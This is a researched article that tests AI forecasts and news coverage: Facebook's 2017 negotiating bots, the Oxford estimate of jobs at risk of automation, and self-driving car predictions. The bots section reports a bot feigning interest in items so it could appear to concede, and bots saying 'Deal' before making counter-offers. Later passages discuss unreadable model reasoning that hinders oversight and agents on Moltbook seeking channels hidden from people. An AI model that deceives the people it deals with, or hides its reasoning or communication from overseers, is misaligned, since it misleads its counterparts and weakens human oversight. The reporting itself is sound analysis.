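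In one of the paper's examples, a bot and a person had to divide four books, two hats and a ball. Each hat was worth 5 points to the bot, and the other items nothing. To the person, each book was worth 1 point and each of the other items 2. The bot first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it asked for just the hats, and the person agreed. The bot scored 10 and the person 6. Nobody had programmed the bot to use this tactic, which Lewis and colleagues call deceptive because the bot had asked for books that were worth nothing to it and then appeared to make a concession by giving them up.

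The researchers paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to play the game with each other, then trained a neural network to imitate the resulting 5,808 conversations. The bot wrote fluent English but gave in too easily. The researchers then tried two improvements. The first was reinforcement learning, with the bot's score in practice negotiations as the reward. The second was to have the bot look ahead by drafting ten possible messages, simulating five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sending the message with the best average result.

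The table shows how the bots did against people they had not met in training. A failed negotiation counts as zero for both sides.

| How the bot worked | Bot's average score | Person's average score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Imitation and reward | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation and looking ahead | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Imitation, reward and looking ahead | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

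In its announcement, Facebook wrote that the performance of its best bot, which combined all three methods, "matched that of human negotiators". That bot scored slightly more than the people it faced, but 43 percent of its negotiations with them produced no deal. Its own average was no higher than the plain imitator's, so its hard bargaining mainly lowered the other side's score. Against the imitator, it had averaged 8.3 points and reached a deal 94 percent of the time. People were less patient with a bot that kept rephrasing the same demand, and often chose to walk away with nothing.

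### Why the English fell apart

The reward depended only on how the bots finally divided the items. Suppose one bot happens to write "i i i" and the other treats this as a claim to three balls. If both record the same deal, they can both earn points, and training makes the exchange more likely next time. A proper English sentence would have earned no more, so over thousands of conversations, two bots that are both learning can drift far from English.

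Lewis and colleagues mention this problem in a single sentence, where they write that updating both bots "led to divergence from human language". They made two changes to prevent it. First, only one bot learned from the reward, while its partner stayed a fixed copy of the imitator. The partner had learned from human conversations, so it was likely to respond badly to a message that no person would write, and the learner would then lose points. Second, the learner received one update based on the human conversations after every four based on reward.

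These measures worked fairly well but did not eliminate the drift. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts what people write, rose from 5.47 for the imitator to 5.86 after reward training. The researchers note that the increase could reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

The final bots also sometimes misused readable words, a problem the press rarely mentioned. Some messages began with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed the people on the other side. According to the researchers, such words usually came just before the end of the human conversations, so the program used them to try to get an offer accepted.

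The gibberish was probably not a language. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, compared it to saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of something, in a remark that the fact-checking site Snopes reprinted. Quartz suggested instead that "iii" might mean "want" or "orange", although the bots didn't trade fruit. The paper doesn't analyse the gibberish. In the sample that the press quoted, one bot sends almost the same line about balls six times. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), thought the sample was strikingly similar to what Google Translate produced when people entered nonsense.

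Still, a Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that such conversations sometimes ended in a successful deal, so some of the messages may have carried information. That would not have been surprising, because earlier in 2017 researchers at OpenAI had deliberately built simulated worlds in which programs had to invent signals to complete a task together. Two programs needed only one-word phrases, while three combined several words for harder tasks.

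### From the paper to the panic

The first reports were mostly sober. *Facebook gives bots ability to negotiate, compromise* (2017), published on the day of the announcement, 14 June, presented the work as a step toward better digital assistants. Within two days, Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic had highlighted what she called "a buried line" about the bots' language, which Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) relayed. On 19 June, The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) qualified its headline with "well, kinda" and described the language as mostly gibberish. Inquirer's *Facebook AI chatbots made up their own language by accident* (2017), published a day later, also did not mention a shutdown.

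LaFrance printed the garbled dialogue, the strangest part of the story, a month before the scare. In her article of 20 June, which also ran as Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), she gave the reasonable explanation that Facebook had changed the system because it wanted bots that could talk to its users. She also consulted Liberman, who doubted that the bots had started a lasting new kind of language.

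The version that spread came from Mark Wilson's article of 14 July on Fast Company's design site, which the Oak Ridge researchers later cited. According to Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* (2017), Wilson wrote that the researchers had noticed a new language and "Then they stopped it." He gave the real reason they stopped it, but he also asked whether people should let machines "gossip out of our earshot". Snopes found no hint of fear-mongering in the article, which is a generous reading given that its headline included the question "Should We Stop It?"

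The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of American governors that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation. Later that month he and Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued about it in public. The chatbot story took off soon afterwards, which Snopes thinks was probably no coincidence. By 28 July IFLScience was reporting that Facebook had "pulled the plug".

In *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI After Bots Invent Own*, Sneha (2017) traced how the story reached India. Most Indian outlets took it from the news agency IANS. IANS cited a Tech Times report of 30 July, which linked to an Inquisitr story of 29 July. The Inquisitr had taken the dialogue from Wilson's article. IANS also wrongly placed the experiment just after the quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg, although Facebook had announced the experiment almost six weeks earlier.

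BGR's *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI* went furthest, claiming that Facebook "had no choice but to shut down the system" because nobody could understand the bots, and referring to "the events of this weekend". A column on TechSpective (2017) speculated that AI systems might learn to cooperate and decide that mankind was a threat. The column was plainly labelled as speculation, but it began by stating as fact that Facebook had shut the system down after discovering the language.

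Some of the alarm came from an expert, so even a reporter who rightly consulted one could have come away with a frightening story. Kevin Warwick, a British professor of robotics, told The Sun that anyone who thought this was not dangerous had "their head in the sand", and that similar behaviour in military robots "could be lethal". IBTimes UK's *Facebook shuts down AI experiment after chatbots start speaking* repeated his remarks below a fairly accurate account of the experiment.

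### What the corrections corrected

In a Facebook post on 31 July, Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible". He wrote that changing the settings of an experiment was not "shutting down AI", or else every researcher who stopped a program would be doing it. Gizmodo published a correction the same day and compared the retellings to a game of telephone, as Smerity had done with the DeepCoder coverage. Lewis told Snopes that "there was no panic" and that the project was still running.

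On 1 August The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* told other journalists to calm down and quoted Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher about to join Carnegie Mellon University. Lipton put some of the blame on company laboratories, accusing them of publishing promotional articles with "the look and feel of journalism". In a mild example, Facebook had announced that the bots "developed their own language for negotiating", a more exciting phrase than the paper's "divergence from human language".

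The corrections also contained mistakes. Gizmodo repeated Wilson's claim that Facebook had built a "generative adversarial network", a different technique in which one network produces imitations and another tries to detect them. The Register wrote that the researchers had found and fixed a software bug, but the software had done what the reward encouraged, and the researchers changed how they trained it.

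Some outlets corrected only part of the story. The Independent changed the text of *Facebook's artificial intelligence robots shut down after they start talking* (2017) but kept the headline. The original opening, which Kirkpatrick (2017) copied on the robotics site Robohub, said Facebook had "shut down two artificial intelligences". The amended version says the company "abandoned an experiment", and a note says the researchers were not afraid of the results. The IANS report in Business Standard, *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017), also included Batra's complaint but still repeated the story he was complaining about.

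Press reports that the bots had invented a language were close to Facebook's own account, which had used almost the same words. The claim that Facebook shut the bots down was misleading but had some basis. Lewis told Snopes that "we stopped those experiments", and when Sneha asked Wilson whether reprogramming the bots had meant shutting them down, he replied, "I mean, probably?" The reports were least accurate about the motive, since nothing in the paper or the announcement suggests that anyone was frightened.

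The journalists who covered the story first have a good defence. Few readers would know what "updating the parameters of both agents" means, so journalists had to simplify it, and "made up their own language" was an acceptable way to do so. A news story also can't include every qualification in a technical paper. But this defence doesn't cover the claim of a panic, which was new and false rather than a simplification. Writers could have avoided it by reading Wilson's article to the end.

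### Unreadable reasoning and the bots of Moltbook

The drift turned out to matter more than the corrections suggested. Many large language models now write out their reasoning before they answer a question. When reinforcement learning rewards them mainly for the final answer, it does little to encourage clear wording, much as with Facebook's bots. In 2025 and 2026 the odd or unreadable passages that sometimes appear in this reasoning became a research subject. They are a practical concern because people read the reasoning to check how a model reached its answer and whether it is doing something it shouldn't. Rewarding readable English would solve only part of the problem, since the bots that wrote "Deal" and then kept bargaining were readable too.

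The headlines of July 2017 could be read as a forecast that within a few years, AI systems would use language that people can't follow, and people would lose control of them. If "a few years" again means 2018 to 2022, the part about language came true three to seven years late, around 2025, in systems that the public used. This is a generous reading, since the odd wording appears in a model's own reasoning and not in a code shared between machines. No private machine language had put AI beyond human control by December 2026, so the gap for that part is at least four to eight years.

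The sceptics were partly wrong too. Liberman offered to bet that neither the bots nor their language would have direct descendants in ten years, and he will probably be proved right in 2027. He also thought the bots were almost certainly not "the leading edge of a durable approach" to solving problems with computers. Their specific design did not last, but today's chatbots, like them, learn first from human text and then from rewards.

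A similar scare came in early 2026 over Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents may post. Some agents appeared to ask for private channels that people could not read, and one technology site reported a call for a "secret language". "It feels like I'm seeing that same movie play out," Batra told Kahn (2026) in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*.

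Facebook's bots drifted from English because training was changing them, but the agents on Moltbook ran on finished models that were learning nothing from their conversations. Kahn argues that the agents were probably imitating the science fiction and online chat in their training data. Batra noted that this data must also include the coverage of his own experiment. People may also have been responsible for some of the posts. A researcher who looked into the three most widely shared screenshots linked two to accounts that marketed messaging apps and found that the third showed a post that did not exist.

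Kahn still sees some danger, because he expects that agents that keep learning through rewards while working together could develop codes people would struggle to read. That scenario is much closer to what happened at Facebook than anything the Moltbook agents wrote, and it is a better reason for concern.

### What studies of AI coverage have measured

Researchers have also studied ordinary AI news systematically, and they found a different problem from killer robots.

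In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018) analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles focused on new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. Companies supplied more of the sources than any other group. The researchers concluded that the coverage often amplified self-interested claims about what AI could do and paid little attention to disagreements about its effects.

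This suggests that AI journalism in those years more often resembled the first reports on Facebook's bots, which followed the company's announcement, than the later ones about a panic. It does not show that the articles were wrong, since a story based entirely on a company's press release may be accurate and an independent critic may be mistaken. But relying on industry makes errors in the companies' favor more likely, because companies rarely announce that their products will fall short.

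Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, covered a much longer period but only one newspaper. They searched more than three million New York Times articles, published from 1986 to the middle of 2016, for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and found just over 8,000. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated it from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which hopes and fears from a list it expressed, if any.

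Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years. Coverage of AI grew sharply after 2009, and so did some fears about it. The share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of the technology was more than three times as high in recent years as in the 1980s. Such articles were still uncommon, with 231 mentions of the fear in the whole collection.

The ratings are approximate. The workers agreed only 70 percent of the time on whether a paragraph was optimistic or pessimistic. To avoid missing rare topics, Fast and Horvitz counted a hope or fear if even one of the three workers had marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. The data also end a year before the chatbot story and come from the New York Times, which is not typical of the sites that spread it.

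Tone is also different from accuracy. Fast and Horvitz quote an optimistic passage from 2010, which reports that experts expect smart machines to "someday tutor students, assist surgeons and safely drive cars". The workers had to judge whether this sounded hopeful, and their answer would not depend on whether the predictions came true.

The health-news research by Sumner and colleagues, which traced much of the exaggeration back to press releases, comes closer to measuring the reporting gap. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues add in a follow-up, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), that scientists share responsibility for their universities' press releases because they approve them. The Facebook case only partly fits this pattern. The invented language was in the company's announcement, but the panic arose later, as websites copied one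 another, so a study that compared only press releases and first reports would have missed it.

Exaggeration of this kind may also be fairly easy to reduce. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports that universities' releases became more careful about causes after the earlier research appeared. The timing alone doesn't prove that the research was responsible. But press officers can check a release against the paper before it goes out, without waiting years as they would have to with a forecast.

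None of these studies tested whether the press's predictions came true. The British study measured topics and sources, the New York Times study measured tone, and the health studies measured faithfulness to the research. A study of accuracy could start from a complete collection such as Fast and Horvitz's and score every testable prediction in it, much as Kott and Perconti did with military forecasts.

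## The claim that 47 percent of jobs were at risk

In September 2013 two Oxford researchers, the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning specialist Michael Osborne, published a paper on which occupations computers could take over. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that about 47 percent of American employment, or some 65 million jobs, was "at risk", and the number stayed in the news for years. *Behind the headline number* (Coelli and Borland, 2019) reports that other researchers had cited the paper more than 4,100 times by August 2019. By then they had also used its estimates for countries from Finland to South Africa.

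### From "at risk" to "will disappear"

Some journalists quickly turned the risk into a certainty. MIT Technology Review gave a 2013 article the careful headline *Report Suggests Nearly Half of U.S. Jobs Are Vulnerable to Computerization*, but wrote beneath it that 45 percent of America's occupations "will be automated within the next 20 years". The article appeared five days before the date on the paper, which may explain why it gave 45 percent rather than 47.

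In September 2015 the BBC published *Will a robot take your job?*, in which Stylianou, Nurse and colleagues let readers search for their occupation and see the likelihood that it "could be automated within the next two decades". They matched the American occupations to British ones, averaging the probabilities where several had to be merged, and reported that 35 percent of British jobs were at high risk. The wording was fair to the research, but a reader who looked up a job would probably have taken the percentage for a personal forecast.

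Two months later, Andy Haldane, the Bank of England's chief economist, gave a larger number in a speech to trade unionists, which Chu (2015) reported in *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England*. Fifteen million was about half of all British jobs, compared with the BBC's 35 percent, but the two figures measure different things. Haldane multiplied each occupation's probability of automation by the number of people in it and added up the results, whereas the BBC's figure counted everyone in the occupations above a cut-off. An occupation with 100,000 workers and a probability of 0.6 would add 60,000 to Haldane's total but nothing to the BBC's, because it is below the cut-off.

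The most exaggerated version appeared in December 2016, when Big Think wrote that all developed nations "will see job loss rates of up to 47%" within 25 years. It attributed this to Art Bilger, a venture capitalist on the board of the Wharton business school, who was citing "a recent Oxford study". Jobs & Hire then retold the article as *47% of Jobs Will Disappear By 2041, Says Business Expert* (2016). By then, an estimate of risk in the United States had become a forecast of job losses across the developed world. The year 2041, which appears nowhere in the Oxford paper, came from adding 25 to 2016.

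In The Conversation's *Should we believe headlines claiming nearly half of all jobs will be lost*, University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland complained that the headlines had almost entirely ignored the difference between what machines could do and what would happen. They admitted that The Conversation had run such headlines too.

Frey and Osborne wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They listed reasons why the number might be lower, including cheap labour, regulation and public resistance. But they also wrote that truck driving "will soon be automated" and that most transport workers were "likely to be substituted by computer capital". Frey later went further. Axios' *Expert doubles down: robots still threaten 47% of U.S. jobs* quotes him as writing that retail work is likely to vanish in the coming decades. The press headlines went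 well beyond the paper's section on its limitations but were a good deal closer to its boldest sentences.

### Seventy judgements and nine features

The estimate began with a workshop at Oxford. Frey and Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers picked the 70 occupations they were most confident about and read descriptions of their tasks in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. They marked an occupation 1 if "state of the art computer-controlled equipment" could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Thirty-seven of the 70 got a 1.

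Next they named three "bottlenecks", kinds of work that machines still found hard, and chose nine features from O\*NET to represent them:

| Bottleneck | Features |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, working in cramped or awkward spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of the fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

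Each occupation now had nine numbers, which a statistical program called a classifier could compare with those of the 70 labelled occupations. The classifier gave every occupation a score, *f*, which was high if the occupations most like it had a 1 and low if they had a 0. It then converted the score into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88 and a score of −2 gives 0.12. An occupation unlike any of the 70 ends up near 0.5, because the classifier has little relevant data. The classifier used the 70 judgements to produce probabilities for 702 occupations, which together covered 97 percent of American jobs. The researchers called an occupation "high risk" if its probability was at least 0.7, and 47 percent of workers were in such occupations.

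They tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the automatable one higher about 89 percent of the time. This shows that the experts were consistent, but they could still have been wrong. If they had misjudged every office job the same way, the classifier would have learned the mistake and still scored well.

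The paper's appendix lists all the probabilities, including these:

| Occupation | Experts' label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | None | 0.99 |
| Accountants and auditors | Automatable | 0.94 |
| Waiters and waitresses | Not automatable | 0.94 |
| Technical writers | Automatable | 0.89 |
| Carpet installers | None | 0.87 |
| Drivers of heavy trucks | None | 0.79 |
| Personal care aides | None | 0.74 |
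| Drivers of light trucks and delivery vehicles | Automatable | 0.69 |
| Computer programmers | None | 0.48 |
| Software developers (applications) | None | 0.042 |
| Writers and authors | None | 0.038 |
| Physicians and surgeons | Not automatable | 0.0042 |

The classifier could override the experts' labels, as it did for waiters. The researchers intended this, since they regarded the labels as imperfect measurements. But some of the results are hard to believe. Programmers were given a probability of automation more than ten times that of software developers, who do much the same work. In the paper itself, the researchers wrote that algorithms might eventually learn from large databases of code to write programs to a human specification, and would probably improve on human programmers. That was a good forecast, but the low probability for software developers in the appendix suggested the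 opposite.

### How firm was the number?

The share of jobs counted as high risk depends heavily on the cut-off of 0.7. When Coelli and Borland repeated the calculation, they got 64 percent with a cut-off of 0.5, 48 percent with 0.7, and 31 percent with 0.9. Their figure at 0.7 is 48 percent rather than 47 because they left out the self-employed. Delivery drivers, whom the experts had called automatable, fall just below the 0.7 cut-off and so are not part of the 47 percent.

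The experts judged what existing technology could do with enough data, and the classifier compared occupations with one another, so neither step estimated when jobs would be automated. Frey and Osborne added the dates afterwards, writing that the jobs could be automated over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They also suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the occupations most likely to be automated going first. Because most probabilities were close to 0 or 1, they expected a first wave of automation, then a plateau, then a second wave. Coelli and Borland reply that this type of model tends to push probabilities towards 0 and 1, particularly when the experts have split the training examples almost evenly.

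Critics object mainly to the experts' labels. The experts knew about machine learning but not necessarily about accounting, which includes interviewing staff and advising clients as well as adding up figures. They were also told to assume that enough data was available, which left out part of the work, since many skilled people spend much of their time finding information.

The ratings for the first bottleneck, dexterity, are a further problem. If dexterity protects a job from automation, the jobs that need the most of it should have low probabilities, but the average manual dexterity rating was 22 in the low-risk occupations and 36 in the high-risk ones. The classifier may have been responding to the fact that jobs requiring skilled hands often require little negotiation or originality. Even so, dexterity wasn't working as a barrier in the model, although the authors had argued that robots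 would probably not master it within a decade or two. OpenAI's trouble with the Rubik's Cube suggests that this argument was more reliable than the model's probabilities.

### Nine percent instead of 47

*The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), by the economists Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, gave the best-known rival estimate, putting only 9 percent of American jobs at high risk. The economists reasoned that people with the same job title do different tasks, so the risk should be estimated from each worker's tasks and not from the occupation as a whole. For example, the Oxford paper gives bookkeeping clerks a 0.98 probability of automation, but only about a quarter of them told a survey that they worked without any teamwork or face-to-face contact.

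The survey, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks adults about their skills and what they do at work. The economists measured how American workers' answers were related to the Oxford probabilities, then used that relationship to calculate a new probability for each worker. The 9 percent estimate therefore depends on the same Oxford judgements about occupations as the 47 percent, but distributes them differently among workers.

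Coelli and Borland doubt that variation among people in the same occupation explains much of the difference. They point out that the survey data sort workers into only 39 broad groups of occupations, which obscures differences between the occupations in each group. Suppose a group consists of two equally large occupations with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.35. By the Oxford method, half of the workers are at high risk. If the data combine the two occupations, every worker gets about 0.65, so the average risk is unchanged but nobody is above the cut-off.

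Both figures depend heavily on a cut-off of 0.7 and on the opinions of the people who met at Oxford in 2013, so journalists who replaced the 47 percent figure with the lower one improved their reporting less than they thought.

### What happened to the jobs

Several groups later checked whether employment had fallen in the occupations with high probabilities of automation. This is a slightly unfair test of the estimate, which was about technical possibility, but a reasonable test of the headlines. It also shows whether the ranking of occupations was useful.

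Coelli and Borland used American data from 2013 to 2018. Employment grew by about 7.4 percent in the high-risk occupations and 10.9 percent in the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full Oxford probabilities predicted growth somewhat better than the simple division into high risk and the rest, explaining about 2 percent of the variation. An older classification, based only on whether a job is routine and whether it is mainly mental or manual, explained 8 percent. Once the economists controlled for that classification, the Oxford probabilities added almost nothing. The number of personal care aides, an occupation with a probability of 0.74, rose from 1.14 million to more than two million.

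The OECD study *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (Georgieff and Milanez, 2021) covered 21 countries from 2012 to 2019 and used a newer measure of risk. Employment rose even in the high-risk occupations, by 6 percent, compared with 18 percent in the low-risk ones. The difference is in the direction the Oxford researchers expected.

In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that favours automation, published *Oops: The Predicted 47 Percent of Job Loss From AI Didn't Happen*. It reported that the United States had added 16 million jobs since 2013. Across occupations, the correlation between risk scores and job loss up to the end of 2021 was 0.26, so the scores accounted for about 7 percent of the variation in job loss. The number of insurance underwriters, who had been given a 0.99 probability of automation, rose by 16.4 percent,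 while the number of recreational therapists, the occupation rated safest, fell by 8.9 percent.

ITIF repeated the headline rather than the paper when it wrote that the Oxford study had predicted technology would eliminate 47 percent of jobs within 20 years. It also declared that the forecast had failed when only nine of the 20 years had passed. Both sides of the public argument were therefore arguing about a prediction that the researchers had said they were not making.

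### Jokes before carpets

To show how little AI had achieved, ITIF observed in the same article that OpenAI's new image generator could make "cool pictures" but could not create a robot that lays carpet. In the Oxford paper, the probability of automation is 0.87 for carpet installers and 0.042 for painters, sculptors and illustrators. The comparison showed that robots were behind schedule, but also that machines had begun to do work that was supposed to be safe. ChatGPT appeared within months of the article.

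Frey and Osborne thought it unlikely that highly creative occupations would be automated "in the next decades". They argued that a computer could easily produce something new, but that someone would have to state human creative values clearly enough to write them into a program. Their example was a subtle joke, which would require knowledge comparable to a person's. Language models avoided the need to spell out these values by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites a 2024 experiment in which people rated ChatGPT's jokes as at least as funny as those written by humans.

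The social bottleneck has weakened too. In 2013 the evidence for it included a yearly contest in which chat programs failed to pass for people. Broady and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which language models scored 82 percent on tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56 percent for people. Choosing the right answer on a test is very different from calming a frightened patient, and Broady and colleagues think AI needs further development before it can do jobs that rely heavily on emotional understanding. They are more confident about robots, citing one that plays badminton and another that recovers after dropping an object. But a demonstration of one skill is weak evidence that a robot would be reliable in ordinary homes.

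The Oxford researchers revised their view in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). They accepted that AI could now do many of the creative and social tasks they had thought safe, especially when people interact through a screen. They still expected face-to-face relationships and physical work in unpredictable places to be hard to automate. They also thought generative AI would mainly help less skilled people produce acceptable text and pictures, exposing experienced workers to more competition without necessarily replacing them.

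"The Future of Employment" (2013) predicted that computers would mostly threaten badly paid jobs that require little education, but the occupations whose tasks language models handle best include writing, programming and translation.

### Employment since the language models

Employment figures do not yet show a collapse in those occupations. Microsoft researchers used 200,000 conversations with the company's assistant, Copilot, to list the occupations in which AI was most and least useful. Broady and colleagues found that employment in 38 of the occupations where AI was most useful rose by 4 percent between 2019 and 2024, to 8.6 million, although it dipped slightly in the last year. Over the same period, employment fell by about 1 percent in 35 of the occupations where AI was least useful.

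They also sorted 70 of these occupations by their 2013 probabilities. Employment fell by an average of 3 percent in the high-risk group and 6 percent in the middle group, and rose by 8 percent in the low-risk group. The old ranking looks partly successful, but the averages appear to weight every occupation equally, however few people it employs. Employment of fashion models, who had a probability of 0.98, rose by 131 percent, and without them the high-risk group's average would be a fall of about 6 percent. The 70 occupations are also an odd selection, since they come from the two ends of the Microsoft list. The pandemic also falls in the middle of the period.

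The individual occupations are more informative. The number of telemarketers fell by 51 percent and the number of proofreaders by 33 percent, consistent with their high estimated probabilities of automation. Interpreters and translators, with a probability of 0.38, declined by 9 percent. The number of writers and authors rose by 4 percent, and the number of technical writers, whom the experts at Oxford had marked as automatable, rose by 9 percent. None of these changes proves that AI was the cause, and telemarketing has had other problems.

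Studies that try to isolate the effect of AI disagree. The payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen that showed the decline among young software developers also covered other occupations. Its first version, from August 2025, found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to the least exposed since late 2022. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) matched surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours. It found no significant effect from chatbots on either, and ruled out an average change of more than 1 percent. Anthropic's study of March 2026 found a faint sign of slower hiring among the young, a result between the other two.

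Some of the disagreement may be only apparent. A firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its existing staff, so a study of existing workers can find no effect while a study of 22-year-olds finds a decline. Denmark and the United States also differ, and the Danish data end in 2024. The disagreement over causes is more serious, because interest rates rose sharply the year ChatGPT appeared.

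Announcements of job cuts are more recent but no easier to interpret. Broady and colleagues report that American employers announced about 300,000 cuts in the first four months of 2026, while technology companies were increasing their spending on AI. A company may dismiss staff to pay for data centres even if it has no AI that can do their work. The total was also half that of the same months in 2025, when the federal government was cutting its workforce.

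### Due in 2033

"A decade or two" from 2013 means some time between 2023 and 2033. The bolder headlines might be read as forecasting that machines would take nearly half of American jobs by 2033. The forecast is already at least three years late if the deadline was 2023, but it isn't due yet if the deadline is 2033. The 30 percent test that Kott and Perconti describe would accept a 20-year forecast that came true at any time from 2027 to 2039. The deadline for the Jobs & Hire version is 2041. Employment data up to 2026 don't suggest losses on that scale, but they are little help in predicting what AI agents might do by 2033.

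Judged roughly by what has happened since, the ranking of occupations was right about telemarketers and many clerks, but it put the automation of much manual work too early and that of creative work too late. The error about creative work concerns tasks more than whole occupations, since language models can write a passable article but had not put most writers out of work by 2024.

Employment statistics for 2033 will show whether the headlines were right, but not whether Frey and Osborne's actual claim was, because a job that a machine could do may survive for decades if human workers are cheaper or customers prefer them. Checking that claim would require going through the 702 occupations again and testing whether machines can do every task in them.

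## Ten million self-driving cars by 2020, and the end of truck driving

Two well-known claims about driving have reached their deadlines. In 2015 Business Insider forecast ten million self-driving cars on the road by 2020, and the Guardian told readers that from 2020 they would each be a "permanent backseat driver". Whether the forecast of ten million came true depends almost entirely on what counts as a self-driving car. In September 2016 the Los Angeles Times said that robots could replace 1.7 million American truckers in the next decade. When that decade ended in September 2026, a few driverless trucks were running on Texas highways, and people were still driving nearly all other trucks.

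### Who is driving at each level

The usual scale of driving automation, from the engineering society SAE, runs from 0 to 5. TechTarget's *self-driving car (autonomous car or driverless car)* explains the lower levels by which controls the car operates, but it is more useful for the person inside to know who has to watch the road.

| Level | What the car does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
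| 0 | Gives warnings at most, or steps in briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed, but not both | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed together | Watches the road and is still the driver |
| 3 | Drives in some conditions, such as a traffic jam | May look away, but must take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives within a set area or set conditions | Nothing, and the driver's seat can be empty |
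| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

People often misunderstand Level 2 because the car can seem to drive itself for an hour at a time. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives a simple test: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." Level 3 reached the public in March 2021, when Honda began leasing 100 cars in Japan whose drivers could legally take their eyes off the road in traffic jams, according to the encyclopedia article *Self-driving car*. Waymo, which began as a Google project, runs taxis at Level 4. Nobody has reached Level 5, in which everyone in the car could sleep through a 200-mile trip. S&P Global Mobility, a forecasting firm, thinks Level 5 cars are unlikely to be on sale by 2035.

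### What Business Insider counted

Business Insider's forecast was mostly about Level 2 cars. It counted any car that could accelerate, brake and steer "with limited or no driver interaction", according to Courtney (2016) in *Study Claims 10 Million Self-Driving Cars Will Be on the Road*. Courtney pointed out that this definition easily covered features already on sale from Tesla, Mercedes-Benz and Infiniti.

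The forecast growth rate also shows that Business Insider's definition of a self-driving car included cars with drivers. It expected the number of cars to rise by 134 percent a year, which multiplies the total by about 70 over five years (2.34⁵), so ten million cars in 2020 implies roughly 140,000 in 2015. No one was selling a driverless car in 2015, so those 140,000 must have been ordinary cars with drivers.

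The same report made two other forecasts that hardly anyone repeated. Cars that could drive a whole journey without help would first appear in 2019, though the law would still require a person behind the wheel. Cars with no driver would not arrive in large numbers until well after 2020.

Some early retellings kept part of the definition. Futurism noted that the figure covered only cars with a human operator. But World Economic Forum (2017) repeated the ten million without the definition, and Stanford Magazine gave the number beside a discussion of what self-driving cars could do for blind people, who could not use a car that needs an attentive driver. By December 2020, Streetsblog USA's *Was 2020 The Year Driverless Cars Became Inevitable?* (2020) was describing the forecast as ten million "fully self-driving cars" and attributing it to the industry's "leading experts".

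Forecasters who used a stricter definition got a much smaller number. In October 2016 the research firm Berg Insight counted only Levels 3 and 4 and expected 200,000 new cars in 2020, as Insurance-Canada.ca's *Autonomous Cars Will Reach Sales Of 24 Million Units In 2030* (2016) reports. An earlier story on Business Insider's own site, *Self-Driving Cars Will Really Take Off In 5 Years*, used figures from the consultants Frost & Sullivan to predict that manufacturers would ship about 180,000 self-driving cars by 2020. Business Insider's later forecast of ten million, for the same year and also for "self-driving cars", was more than 50 times larger.

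### Where the dates came from

The Guardian's headline is harder to defend by appealing to the definition of a self-driving car, since a permanent backseat driver never drives. But the newspaper did not invent the 2020 date. *There's No Such Thing as Self-Driving Cars, Not Yet Anyway* (2020) reports that technology companies were claiming in 2015 that fully autonomous cars would be on the road by 2020, and that Ford responded by promising them for 2021. ABI Research's *Car OEMs Target 2021 for Rollout of SAE Levels 4 and 5* described 2021 as a "quasi-universal" target among carmakers.

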